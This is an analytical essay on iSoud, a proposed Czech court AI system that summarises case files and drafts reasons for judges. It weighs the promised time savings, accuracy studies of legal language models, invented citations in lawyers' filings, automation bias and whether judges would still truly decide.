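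Brazil's Socrates is closer to the appeal side of iSoud. It examines every appeal to the country's Superior Court of Justice, together with the earlier decisions in the case, and recommends relevant laws and precedents to judges and clerks. It dates from 2019 and is listed as "functional" in the Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), a list of court AI tools recorded by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. The same list includes a Serbian case-law database with a search module that recognises terms used in similar contexts. "Functional" means that a court has the tool in operation. It doesn't show whether the tool saves time, so the list is not evidence for the figure of 229,000 hours.

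The same caution applies to percentages that courts and suppliers announce. A percentage is a measurement if it comes from timed cases, with a comparison group and with checking time included, but an estimate if it is what a project's leader expects or what judges guess in a survey, however precise it looks. Horáček's figure, as Brejlová relays it, is an estimate.

### The missing electronic case file

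The time spent using iSoud includes getting documents into it, and the Czech courts have long lacked a full electronic court file. Work on one, known as eSpis, began in 2008. The League of Human Rights describes repeated postponements and a launch date that had slipped to 2026. eSpis was still unfinished in June 2026.

The League argues that without eSpis the courts cannot use AI effectively, or offer remote access to files and automated delivery of documents. The point about AI is a little too strong, because a judge can upload a claim to iSoud without any national system, and filings from lawyers usually arrive electronically through the state's data-box service. But someone has to collect the documents, scan whatever exists only on paper and make sure nothing is missing. If that took ten minutes in each of the 229,000 hypothetical cases, it would take about 38,000 hours a year, one-sixth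 of the promised saving. If clerks did the work instead, judges would keep that time, but the courts would need the equivalent of 22 full-time clerks.

A good summary would be most useful for long files, but these are also the hardest to upload in full, because they are the most likely to contain years of paper documents, expert reports and records of hearings. A judge who uploads only the two main filings saves time on scanning but gets a summary of only a small part of the dispute.

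An electronic file would help only if iSoud could read from it. The courts' existing systems have trouble exchanging data, according to the League, and participants at the June conference asked for compatible ones. If eSpis arrives without a connection to iSoud, judges will have to download documents from eSpis and upload them to iSoud.

### Where the freed hours would go

Horáček wants judges to spend the time saved on their cases and on looking up earlier judgments. That would make the benefit hard to see in the usual statistics, which are already good. When the ministry presented its figures for 2025, Petr Šuk, the Supreme Court's vice-president, said that Czech courts were the second fastest in Europe in civil and commercial disputes. According to the Supreme Court, Tejc said at the same event that the courts as a whole were not overloaded and that proceedings in many areas were close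 to their shortest ever. If iSoud works as Horáček hopes, judges might give better reasons and fewer appeals might succeed, while cases take about as long as they do now.

National figures don't show the differences between courts. Januš reports in *Pryč s okresními soudy, justiční spor jako projekt roku* that lawyers who answered a survey by the website legalweb broadly agreed that the state should even out the workload of courts and judges. Saving an hour for a judge with few cases does not help people waiting at a busy court unless cases or judges can move between courts.

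The plan to abolish 27 district courts is partly meant to make it easier to move judges. Hospodářské noviny reported that the first stage, planned for January 2028, would focus on Prague, Brno and Plzeň, and the other regions would follow a year later. Most of the places affected would keep a branch for basic matters such as child custody. Tejc expects larger courts to let judges specialise. When colleagues are on holiday at a small court now, criminal judges may have to take guardianship cases and civil judges may have to decide whether to keep suspects in custody.

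Tejc also wants to reduce the number of judges by up to 100 after the mergers, according to Novinky. The reported reasons for the reform are specialisation, speed and the cost of running many small courts. They don't support speculation that the ministry is counting on iSoud to replace the judges, even though 100 judges at 1,700 hours each would work 170,000 hours a year, which is close to Horáček's figure.

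Lukáš Dořičák, a lawyer at the firm ARROWS, argues in legalweb's *Souběžně s reformou soudní mapy musí stát investovat do digitalizace a AI* that the state must invest in digitalisation and AI while it redraws the court map, not afterwards. His argument is about the timing of spending and doesn't support any particular estimate of the hours judges could save.

Tomáš Rychlý, president of the Judges' Union, said in Radiožurnál's *Justice je dobře fungující systém* (2026) that he knew of no thorough analysis behind the planned court mergers, and that reformers should test the benefits, costs and risks before changing a system that works well. Two days later the union criticised the plan as rushed, according to Respekt's *Soudcovská unie zkritizovala Tejcův plán na slučování jako uspěchaný* (2026). Rychlý was talking about court buildings and boundaries, but the same test would suit iSoud, and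 it would cost much less to run on software than on 27 courts.

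## How accurate AI-written legal drafts are

A trial of iSoud would have to measure mistakes as well as time, and some mistakes are much easier to find than others. A judge with a case-law database can discover in a minute that a judgment cited in the draft does not exist, but nothing in the draft shows that the summary left out a fact.

Suppose the judge in the invented loan dispute makes only a quick check, reading the draft material once and looking up each source it cites without going back to the file. Five kinds of error could be in the text:

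| Error | Example in Dvořáková's case | Would the quick check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A Supreme Court judgment whose file number is in no database | Yes |
| Real source that does not support the point | A genuine judgment on limitation that concerns a different kind of claim | Only if the judge reads it instead of just confirming that it exists |
| Missing fact | No mention of Navrátil's letter | No |
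| Wrong rule | The letter starts a new three-year period instead of a ten-year one | Only if the judge knows the rule or looks it up |
| One-sided reasoning | Every argument for dismissing the claim and none against | Rarely, because the text looks complete |

The wrong rule in this example would not change the result. The three years counted from the letter ran until September 2026, and Dvořáková sued in February, so she would still win. The draft would pass a test that counted only correct outcomes, although its reasons misstate the law and another judge might copy them.

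One-sided reasoning is a particular risk for iSoud, because the model writes its arguments after the judge has picked the outcome. The parties could also push the model in their favour. Courts should expect lawyers to write submissions with the court's AI system in mind, warn Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*

### Three models sit a Polish exam

The published test closest to iSoud's task comes from Poland. The National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts, and the Public Procurement Office, which supports it, wanted to know how much language models could help the chamber's members. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the chamber's 2025 qualifying exam: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model that anyone can download. The team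 gave the models the exam after the human candidates had taken it, under the same time limits and without seeing the questions in advance. The official examiners marked the models' uncorrected answers.

The first part had 50 multiple-choice questions. Using retrieval, GPT-4.1 got 74% right and Bielik 70%. Claude answered only 30 questions in the hour allowed, because its provider limits how fast users can send requests, and got 20 right. The examiners had expected scores above 90%.

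In the second part, candidates had two hours to write a reasoned decision on a described case and needed 50 points out of 100 to pass. The researchers also gave the models' decisions to another model, GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, to see whether it could replace the examiners.

| Model | Total from the examiners | Total from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, examiners (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
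|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

All three models failed, and none earned any points for its use of legal provisions. They cited articles that do not exist and applied real ones to issues those articles do not cover. The models could search a collection of past rulings and legal commentary, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

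GPT-4.1's decision was the most deceptive. It earned 18 of the 20 points for structure, but when the examiners read it closely, they found an invented problem that was not in the case. Claude's decision got the outcome largely right but gave contradictory reasons for it. Even the examiners thought at first that the models' decisions looked legally sound, and a busy judge who skims such a draft would probably be reassured by it.

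The test used one case and one answer from each model, so the exact scores mean little. The published comments are also inconsistent about how many adjudicators the case required. Claude was criticized for naming one instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one. That inconsistency is too minor to explain three zeros in a category worth 30 points.

The models did far better at a narrower task. Karp and colleagues had them extract 16 formal details from each of 101 past cases, including the date of the appeal, the fee paid and whether a representative had attached a power of attorney. GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, but if the errors occurred independently, about one case in four would contain at least one, and a single wrong date can decide a limitation dispute.

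### What retrieval adds

Engel and colleagues tested whether giving an AI model legal material improves its decisions. They used 13 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly. For each case, the models received a short statement of the facts prepared by the court's registry, decided whether the country had violated the right, and gave reasons. The researchers compared these answers with the court's judgments.

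They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5, the last at two levels of reasoning effort. Each worked under six conditions. The retrieved material came from the court's guide to its own case law, either as passages similar to the facts or through a map of how the legal concepts connect. On average, the models did better as the material became more organised:

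| What the model received with the facts | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| An outline of the legal test | 75% |
| Similar passages from the guide | 80% |
| Material found through the map of concepts | 87% |
| Passages and map material side by side | 90% |
| Both, first merged into a plan for analysing the case | 96% |

This is the best evidence that a well-designed assistant could be accurate. It also suggests that telling a model how judges reason helps very little unless the model also gets the legal sources. If iSoud doesn't retrieve case law, the top two rows are a better guide to its accuracy than the bottom row.

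With only 13 cases, though, each case accounts for almost eight percentage points, so the 23-point gain from the best condition could plausibly be anything from about 10 to 35 points. Some individual results were also odd. At high effort, GPT-5 got 11 cases right from the facts alone but only seven when it also had similar passages, so poorly organised retrieval can reduce accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest models in the study, got five right from the facts alone, fewer than flipping a coin would on average, and 11 under the best condition.

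Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 13 right without any help, but the judgments may have been in its training data, so Engel and colleagues also included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data predate all 13. GPT-4o went from 10 correct to 13, and DeepSeek-R1 from about eight to 11. This check does not fully rule out prior exposure to the judgments, because GPT-5, which has later training data, wrote the plan that both models received under the best condition. A strict test would also have to check that the guide, which is from 2025, does not discuss the test cases.

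The evidence on reasoning is weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the written answers rose from 0.64 to 0.78, with the largest improvements in citing precedents and showing where claims came from. But most of that score came from grading by language models. GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 points to work that Polish examiners had marked zero, so such scores need checking against human marks before a court relies on them.

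A high reasoning score was also weak evidence that the outcome was right. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one would have the better score only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In two of the conditions with retrieval, answers with better scores were slightly less likely to be correct. A judge therefore can't rely on the quality of the argument to tell whether the result is right.

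AI legal research tools can invent content even when they look up real documents. Karp and colleagues cite an earlier study that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in commercial tools of this kind, including products from Lexis and Westlaw. According to Malý, the tools available to Czech courts search only free public sources, which leaves out paid commentaries and databases.

Both experiments also gave the models facts that had already been selected for relevance. An exam question states the relevant facts and usually leaves out the rest, and the registry's statement had reduced each human rights case to its essentials. Neither experiment could therefore show whether a model would notice a small detail, such as half a sentence about annex 4.

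### Newer models and other benchmarks

The models in both studies are old as of December 2026. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet came out in spring 2025, and neither study includes the leading models of the past few months. Current models are much better at long chains of reasoning, and one of them might well pass the Polish exam. The scores therefore poorly predict what iSoud could do with a current model. The studies are more useful as a warning about how to test iSoud, because fluent text misled a model acting as grader and, briefly, the examiners.

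Standard benchmarks are of limited help. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews collections of legal tasks from countries including China, the United States, South Korea and Switzerland. Many of the tasks ask a model to classify a text, choose an answer or predict a judgment. For longer writing, the usual automatic scores measure how closely the output resembles a reference text, a weakness the JusBuild tests shared. Human experts can grade the reasoning step by step, but they must first write detailed marking schemes, which makes large tests expensive. Hu and colleagues add that researchers have not yet evaluated legal hallucination systematically.

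Neither the Polish exam nor the Strasbourg cases involved Czech law. The Polish result is closer to the Czech setting because Polish is a related language and Polish courts also work mainly from codes and statutes. Brejlová reports no benchmark score for iSoud in any language.

### Habernal's objections and Horáček's hopes

These results give some support to Ivan Habernal's criticism after the June conference, where speakers showed tools for legal research, case-law analysis, transcript processing and drafting material for judges. According to RC Trust (2026), Habernal warned that language models in the justice system are "already a real thing".

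His complaint about severe hallucinations fits the Polish exam well, though it may fit current models less well. His complaint about missing evaluation applies to any model a court uses, including better ones. His objection to companies' cloud-based models also bears on accuracy, because a provider can replace the model behind a service, and the court's earlier test results then describe a model the service no longer uses.

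Habernal has a stake in this question through UX4TRIAL, the High Court research project on drafting appeal decisions and on finding and interpreting sources. The project is based on the idea that a system must present its output so that judges can rely on it. For an appeal, that could mean linking each sentence of a draft to the page of the file or the paragraph of the judgment that supports it, but RC Trust does not describe the prototype in that detail. It also gives no accuracy figures, so there is no basis yet for saying that UX4TRIAL drafts better than iSoud.

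The studies make parts of Horáček's forecast of better decisions believable. A model that extracts dates and fees with 98% accuracy could catch a deadline that a judge had miscounted, and good retrieval could find a precedent that nobody had cited. But the studies compare models with each other or with an answer key, so they don't test whether judges decide better with iSoud. Testing that would require comparing rulings written with and without it. Judges also make mistakes, so an imperfect assistant could still improve on current practice.

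### Invented citations in Czech filings

The best-documented AI errors in Czech courts are in documents filed by lawyers. On 15 October 2025 the Supreme Administrative Court dealt with a lawyer who had submitted several long statements full of citations. The judges had to check every citation and found that the quoted passages were not in the decisions cited and that some of the decisions did not exist. The court concluded that the lawyer had very probably misused AI and refused to award the client the costs of those statements, according to epravo.cz's *Možné důsledky nesprávného použití AI v procesních podáních* (2026).

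Six weeks later, on 1 December, the Constitutional Court fined a lawyer 25,000 crowns, a quarter of the maximum. The complaint relied on decisions of the Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights that did not exist or that the lawyer had grossly misrepresented. The court inferred the use of AI from the style, which included an anglicism, clipped sentences, inconsistent citation formats and confusion between two types of the court's own decisions. It said lawyers are fully responsible for what they file, whoever or whatever helped them write it. The epravo.cz article, by two lawyers, supports the fine but is more wary of refusing to award costs, because that hurts a client who may not know AI was used.

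Both cases involved invented decisions as well as real ones that did not support the lawyer's point, and the real ones are harder to catch.

CENDAI's public database collects decisions of this kind, and lists kept abroad show that recorded cases have increased quickly. A worldwide database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, held about 712 decisions by December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A British list had reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases by October 2026, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

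None of these counts is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly. The counts could have risen because AI use spread and judges became more suspicious, even if the models improved. The lists also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Charlotin mainly includes cases where a court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. A lawyer whose AI summary left out an important letter would probably not appear in any of the lists.

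The filings are weak evidence about iSoud's software, because the lawyers may have used a free chatbot with no access to case law. They are better evidence about its users. Lawyers have professional duties, and their clients' money is at stake, yet some signed text they had not checked. *Úředník použil vymyšlené rozsudky od umělé inteligence. Soud jeho rozhodnutí přesto podržel* (Pokorný, 2026) reports that a public official also cited invented judgments in a decision. When a lawyer cites a case, the opponent and then the judge may check it. But if a false citation is in the judge's own draft, the parties first see it in the ruling, and the loser may have to appeal to correct it.

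An invented citation could also get from a filing into a ruling. Suppose Navrátil's lawyer cites a Supreme Court judgment that does not exist. iSoud's summary could accurately report that the defence relies on this judgment. But if the judge then chose to dismiss the claim, the model might reuse the citation as support, because it was in the uploaded text. A check of only the citations the model had added would miss it. iSoud would need to look up every citation, including those in the filings, and flag any it could not find. This would help judges even if they never used the drafts.

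### The test iSoud would need

A fair test would use complete files from finished Czech cases, including annexes, scans and records of hearings. It should include routine and contested claims, at both first instance and appeal, since iSoud is meant to handle both stages. The cases should be newer than the model's training data, because Czech courts publish many rulings and the model could otherwise repeat one from that data. Cases in which an appeal court overturned the first ruling would be especially useful, because the first judge's mistake is already known.

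The testers should also plant difficulties in the files, such as a decisive letter in an annex, an invented citation in a filing, or a precedent that a later judgment has replaced. For some files, they should tell iSoud to argue for the wrong outcome. A good system would warn that the file contains strong evidence against that outcome. If iSoud's drafts were equally confident whether the outcome was right or wrong, judges would need to know that before using it.

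Three groups of similar judges should handle the same files: one without AI, one with the Copilot assistant the courts already have, and one with iSoud. Testing iSoud's drafts on their own would show how often the software fails, but only comparing the groups would show how many of those failures judges catch and whether the finished rulings are better. The Copilot group would show what iSoud adds to a tool the courts already use, which is what they would be paying for.

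Experienced judges and legal academics from outside the project should grade the texts without knowing which group wrote each one. Two graders should mark each ruling separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and record whether an error could have changed the outcome. They would need the full case file to notice omissions. Software can confirm that a cited judgment exists, but a person should check that it supports the point. A model could take over some of the marking only after its marks had matched the human ones on a sample.

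Serious errors may be rare, so the test would have to be large. If graders find none in a sample, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of drafts, by a common statistical rule. After a test of 100 drafts with no serious errors, the rate could therefore still be 3%, or nearly 6,900 seriously flawed drafts a year at 229,000 cases, the number used earlier to illustrate Horáček's estimate. With 1,000 drafts and no serious errors, the maximum would fall to about 690 a year. The courts would also have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the provider changed the model.

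## Whether the judge still decides

Horáček, iSoud's own promoter, was among the panellists who agreed in June 2026 that final decisions, and the responsibility for them, must stay with judges. The summary of the discussion by Vrchní soud v Praze doesn't explain what a judge must do for a decision to count as the judge's own. A signature can't be enough, because a judge could sign a stack of rulings without reading them. In Dvořáková's claim against Navrátil, deciding would involve at least four kinds of work:

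| Part of deciding | In the loan dispute | Who would do it with iSoud |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the evidence | Is the letter genuine, and is it about this loan? | The judge, perhaps starting from the system's summary |
| Choosing the outcome | Grant the claim or dismiss it | The judge |
| Giving reasons | Explain why the letter did or did not restart the limitation period | The system drafts, the judge edits |
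| Answering for the result | Face an appeal or public criticism | The judge |

Responsibility for the ruling is the easiest part to settle. Under both Czech and European law, the judge who issues a ruling is responsible for it, according to Úlehlová's *Artificial Intelligence in Civil Judicial Proceedings* (2025). iSoud would not change that. But responsibility only determines who takes the blame. A minister is responsible for thousands of letters the ministry sends, but does not decide the content of each one.

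The reasons for a decision are a harder case. Úlehlová notes that Czech procedural law requires them to be convincing and comprehensible. A language model may well produce text that meets this standard even if the judge has never thought about the arguments in it.

### The argument from the judge's choice

A defender of iSoud could argue as follows:

1. The judge chooses the outcome.
2. The system only writes material to fit that choice.
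3. The judge checks the material, corrects it and signs the ruling.
4. Anyone who chooses the outcome, checks the reasons and signs the ruling has decided the case.

It follows that a judge who uses iSoud still decides. The steps in the project's description, as Brejlová reports them, support the first two premises, and the June speakers' call for thorough human checking supports the third. The argument is valid, and it may also be sound for a careful judge. But each premise could be false for a judge in a hurry, and nobody reading the ruling would notice.

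A judge who reads the summary of Dvořáková's case and dismisses her claim has chosen the outcome, but without the fact that mattered most, because the summary left out Navrátil's letter. Úlehlová uses the term "tunnel vision" for the risk that a tool's selection of material can steer a decision even when the tool looks purely supportive.

In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, similarly warns colleagues that if they turn to AI before reviewing the record and hearing the arguments, the tool may shape their analysis and they may not think critically about the case. Schlegel suggests starting with issues where the judge already knows the answer. A judge using iSoud can still read the file first, but the order of steps in its workflow encourages turning to the tool first.

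The system writes material to fit the outcome the judge has chosen, but an outcome doesn't include the reasons for a ruling. A court could dismiss Dvořáková's claim because she sued too late, because the letter is a forgery, because it concerns a different debt, or because Navrátil had already repaid her. The court would be telling her something very different in each case, and she would have different grounds for an appeal. If the judge enters only "dismiss", the model has to pick a reason, and it then makes a finding that the judge should make.

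A court in Shenzhen, China, uses a procedure very close to iSoud's that deals with this problem better. *Umělá inteligence a soudní přezkum* (Pomahač, 2026) describes it, drawing on a 2024 study by Liu and Li. The AI system helps summarise the facts and drafts the factual part of the judgment, which judges usually have to supplement from the evidence and the hearings. The judges then enter their decision on every disputed issue, the system generates the reasons, and the judges edit them. In Dvořáková's case, a Shenzhen judge would have to state separately whether the letter acknowledged this debt. That helps only if the letter is on the list of issues, but the procedure leaves the model much less to decide. iSoud's makers could adopt this method without changing anything else.

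**The judge checks the material.** Karp and colleagues reported how Polish examiners marked rulings written by models. The examiners said of these rulings that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The premise therefore depends on judges reading carefully, and experiments are needed to test whether they would keep doing so.

**Choosing, checking and signing amount to deciding.** This premise is about what "deciding" means, and it is true only if the checking goes deep enough. One reasonable test is whether the judge could, without the draft, explain to Dvořáková face to face why she lost and answer her best point. A judge who could do this has decided the case, whoever typed the reasons, while one who would have to look up the answer in the draft has done little more than approve a decision.

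### When the reasons won't come

Writing reasons also tests the outcome. American judges sometimes say an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify the result they have picked and find that the argument breaks down. They then go back to the file or change the result.

Suppose the judge in the loan dispute writes the dismissal without iSoud. After explaining that three years had passed, the judge would probably want to add that nothing had interrupted or restarted the period. An experienced judge would hesitate before writing that sentence, because it is a claim about the whole file, and might look through the annexes and find the letter. With iSoud, the model can argue for any outcome, and it either writes that sentence or leaves it out, so the judge has no reason to hesitate and check the file.

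Defenders can reply that this overstates the role of writing, since judges often decide by intuition and find the reasons afterwards. Some experiments support this reply. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case came in four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant but influenced the judges. GPT-4o applied the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, as law students had done in the same experiment.

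Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the result needs support from other studies. The sequel, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), supports it only in part. In its experiment, professional judges again paid little attention to the law, but sympathy did not sway them. In both experiments, something other than the legal rules drove many of the judges' choices, but the findings differ on what it was.

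If judges decide that way, it is a poor argument for iSoud. Suppose a judge dismisses Dvořáková's claim because Navrátil, who lost his surgery in a fire, seems to deserve a break. If the judge had to write the reasons, they would have to find a legal ground, and might fail. A model that is good with precedent would find one in seconds and write reasons that don't reveal the sympathy. Pomahač describes a related problem in Shenzhen, where using the system may reinforce judges' prejudices and make judges less likely to reflect on them and correct them. The concern comes from a survey of the judges involved, so the size of any effect is unknown, but the mechanism is plausible. Better models would not remove the problem, because judges are likely to rely more on a system as it gets better at writing reasons.

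Judges could ask for material supporting each outcome. In Dvořáková's case this might well turn up the letter. Liu and Li's study includes a similar idea, in which the system would show arguments for and against the judge's original decision and courts would instruct judges to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports a view one already holds. Pomahač adds that nobody knows how well this would work. A judge who has already chosen might skim the opposing text. Showing both sets of arguments before the choice seems more promising, although it doubles the reading and uses up some of the time saved.

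### The comparison with judicial assistants

Judges already sign many rulings whose reasons their assistants drafted, and hardly anyone believes that the judges didn't decide those cases. So a judge doesn't have to write the reasons personally to decide a case.

But the comparison with human assistants doesn't show that iSoud is harmless. A human assistant who can't justify the chosen outcome can tell the judge, so the judge still gets the warning that would have come from trying to write the justification. A language model usually writes the justification anyway, even if it has to invent support. iSoud would be more like a good human assistant if it warned the judge when the file contradicted the chosen outcome.

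Human assistants in different courts make different mistakes, and a judge learns over the years that one is weak on costs and another overlooks annexes. If every court used the same model, the same mistakes would appear in all of them at once. A tendency to miss acknowledgements of debt could affect hundreds of loan disputes before an appeal court noticed the pattern. But a central team could correct such a fault for every court in a day, which is impossible with several hundred human assistants.

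According to Pomahač, Karel Šimka, president of the Supreme Administrative Court, has suggested that digital technology will bring no more and no less justice than typewriters did when they replaced quill and ink. The comparison suits data boxes and electronic files but fits iSoud badly, because iSoud, unlike a typewriter, could produce arguments. Ivo Pospíšil, a judge of the same court, told a seminar in November 2024 that judges should not let anyone take away their deliberation, their responsibility or the excitement of making their own decisions. Judges using iSoud would keep the responsibility, but whether they kept the deliberation would depend largely on how they used it.

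### What happens when people check AI's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Anchoring is a pull towards the first figure or suggestion a person sees. The two are easy to confuse, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI support in pathology, measures them separately by comparing people's estimates with and without AI. It counts new errors made with the AI as automation bias, and a shift from a person's own estimate towards the machine's as anchoring.

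Anchoring could be harder to see in court. Suppose a judge would have awarded an injured cyclist 100,000 crowns, but reads a draft that proposes 60,000 and settles on 75,000. That amount may be within the reasonable range, so nobody can point to a mistake, but the cyclist receives 25,000 crowns less because of the draft.

Legal training doesn't make judges immune to cognitive biases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies of anchoring, confirmation bias and hindsight bias in professional judges. A well-known American study of 167 federal magistrate judges found that anchoring and framing could lead them into errors, according to Thomson Reuters' *invisible judgments*. These findings make it likely that judges would lean towards an AI draft, but they don't show how strongly, because the judges studied were not working with AI drafts.

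The most detailed recent evidence on people checking an AI system's legal work is more encouraging. It comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), in which Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues describe a tool they built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles. The tool handles debt cases in which the defendant has not responded and the creditor asks to win by default. It checks the case papers against a list of legal requirements, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each, and shows the passages it relied on. It uses GPT-4.1, one of the models that failed the Polish exam.

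The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. On average, students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. The results for four of the seven requirements show how the benefit varied:

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
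|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they did slightly better with it than it did alone, though these small differences could be due to chance. They also showed some automation bias. In a few cases, they followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly. The gains from following good advice outweighed these losses.

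Most cases had no defects, so overall accuracy can be high even when reviewers miss the most serious flaws. In 11 of the 204 reviews in each group, the case had a flaw serious enough that the creditor should have lost. Students rejected the claim in nine of these reviews with the tool and eight without it. The tool therefore made little difference here, although 11 reviews are too few to be sure. It helped much more with claims for too much money, where students caught 17 of 18 with the tool and 11 without it.

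iSoud differs from this tool in ways that make the result hard to transfer. The Los Angeles tool answers narrow questions that have a correct answer, and a student can check each one by looking at a highlighted line. iSoud would write continuous arguments for a result the judge has already chosen. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that let them check the evidence reduced this. On that evidence, the most useful change to iSoud's drafts would be a link from every factual statement to the page of the file that supports it, although links can't reveal an omission.

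Worledge and colleagues also describe two experiments from 2024 that are closer to iSoud's two products. In one, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI summaries or with AI highlighting in the original text. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the other, 59 law students drafted much faster with GPT-4, while the quality of their work changed little or not at all. If this pattern held for judges, iSoud's drafts would be more useful than its summaries, and highlighting the important passages in the file might work better than summarising them. Highlighting would also keep judges reading the original documents. However, the students used older models, and a current one would probably write better summaries.

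None of these law-student experiments tested whether an experienced judge notices mistakes in reasons that support the judge's own choice. Such mistakes are harder to catch than those in a neutral recommendation, because people are less likely to look for faults in an argument they already agree with. Judges know far more law than students, which should help them notice a wrong rule but not a missing page.

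A much larger experiment has begun to study judges themselves. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges who got the assistant with the tailored training were more likely to adopt it. This suggests that a short course could strongly affect how many Czech judges use iSoud. The course should also teach judges when to distrust the output, since those who adopt iSoud won't necessarily use it carefully.

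### Routine and the loss of skill

The Los Angeles study took four hours, but a Czech judge might use iSoud for ten years, and careful checking is much harder to keep up for that long.

The claim that the judge checks everything would become less true as iSoud improved, because errors would be rarer and it would be harder to stay alert for them. Suppose one draft in 50 contains a serious error, and a judge uses iSoud for 100 cases a year, spending half an hour checking each. That is 50 hours of checking to find two errors. If the system improves to one error in 500 drafts, the judge will find one every five years, after 250 hours of checking. Few people would stay alert for that long, and a judge with a full calendar would have a good excuse not to. Better software could still produce fewer wrong rulings overall, since there would be fewer errors to miss.

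The Shenzhen judges each complete about 400 cases a year with the system. If they worked the 1,700 hours a year assumed earlier for a Czech judge, they would have four and a quarter hours per case, including hearings. Pomahač reports a tendency to use the system's suggestions without much thought when the workload is heavy.

Habits would also vary from judge to judge. Malý describes users in the Czech courts who range from conservatives and sceptics to very active pioneers, some of whom use unofficial tools. Sceptics might check every line or refuse to use iSoud, while pioneers would probably use it most and might trust it too soon. A court could measure the effect of routine by testing judges with planted difficulties in their first week with iSoud and again six months later.

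Judges' drafting skills could also fade. According to *What the Scores Miss* (2026), research with British judges found that they wanted any AI tool to be transparent, to produce output they could verify, and to protect the drafting skills they had built up over years. The paper presents a tool designed around these wishes. As a judge writes a sentence, the tool searches about 4,000 British judgments and shows several real sentences similar to it. It never writes new text. Its designers argue that a single AI-written suggestion anchors the user and reduces deliberation, while several examples encourage comparison.

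iSoud would do what these designers are trying to avoid, by giving the judge one finished line of argument. But there is little direct evidence about how much skill judges would lose. The designers have planned a study with judges and law clerks, who would draft for ten minutes with the tool and ten minutes without it. This could show whether the tool helps people understand how their court writes. It could not show what happens to a judge who stops writing reasons for five years.

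Judges who learned to write before iSoud arrived might lose their skill slowly and only in part. New judges and judicial assistants are a greater worry, because they learn to reason about cases largely by drafting. Someone who has never had to build an argument about limitation from an untidy file may not know which sentence should prompt a search through the annexes. They would also be worse at checking iSoud's work, which would weaken the safeguard that is supposed to make the tool acceptable. Courts could reduce the risk with little effort by having trainees, and perhaps everyone, write some of their rulings without iSoud.

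### An uncontested debt

A phone company sues a customer for 4,300 crowns, attaches the contract and the unpaid bills, and the customer never replies. The judge has no testimony to weigh and no competing account of what happened. If the documents meet the legal conditions, the company wins.

The argument from the judge's choice is strongest for simple money claims, because the outcome depends on a short list of conditions, the reasons are much the same every time, and a judge can check everything in a few minutes. Úlehlová sees these claims as the most suitable area for automation. She would even consider letting claimants choose a faster procedure in which AI generates the decision and either a judge approves it or a human court hears any appeal. Estonia has tested a rule-based system that drafted decisions on claims of up to 7,000 euros, and a person could then review the drafts.

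Uncontested cases also show that, even without AI, judges and their staff may sign off on a decision without weighing the evidence. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. When Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that creditors had won by default, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing the requirements the audit covered, although six had fatal defects.

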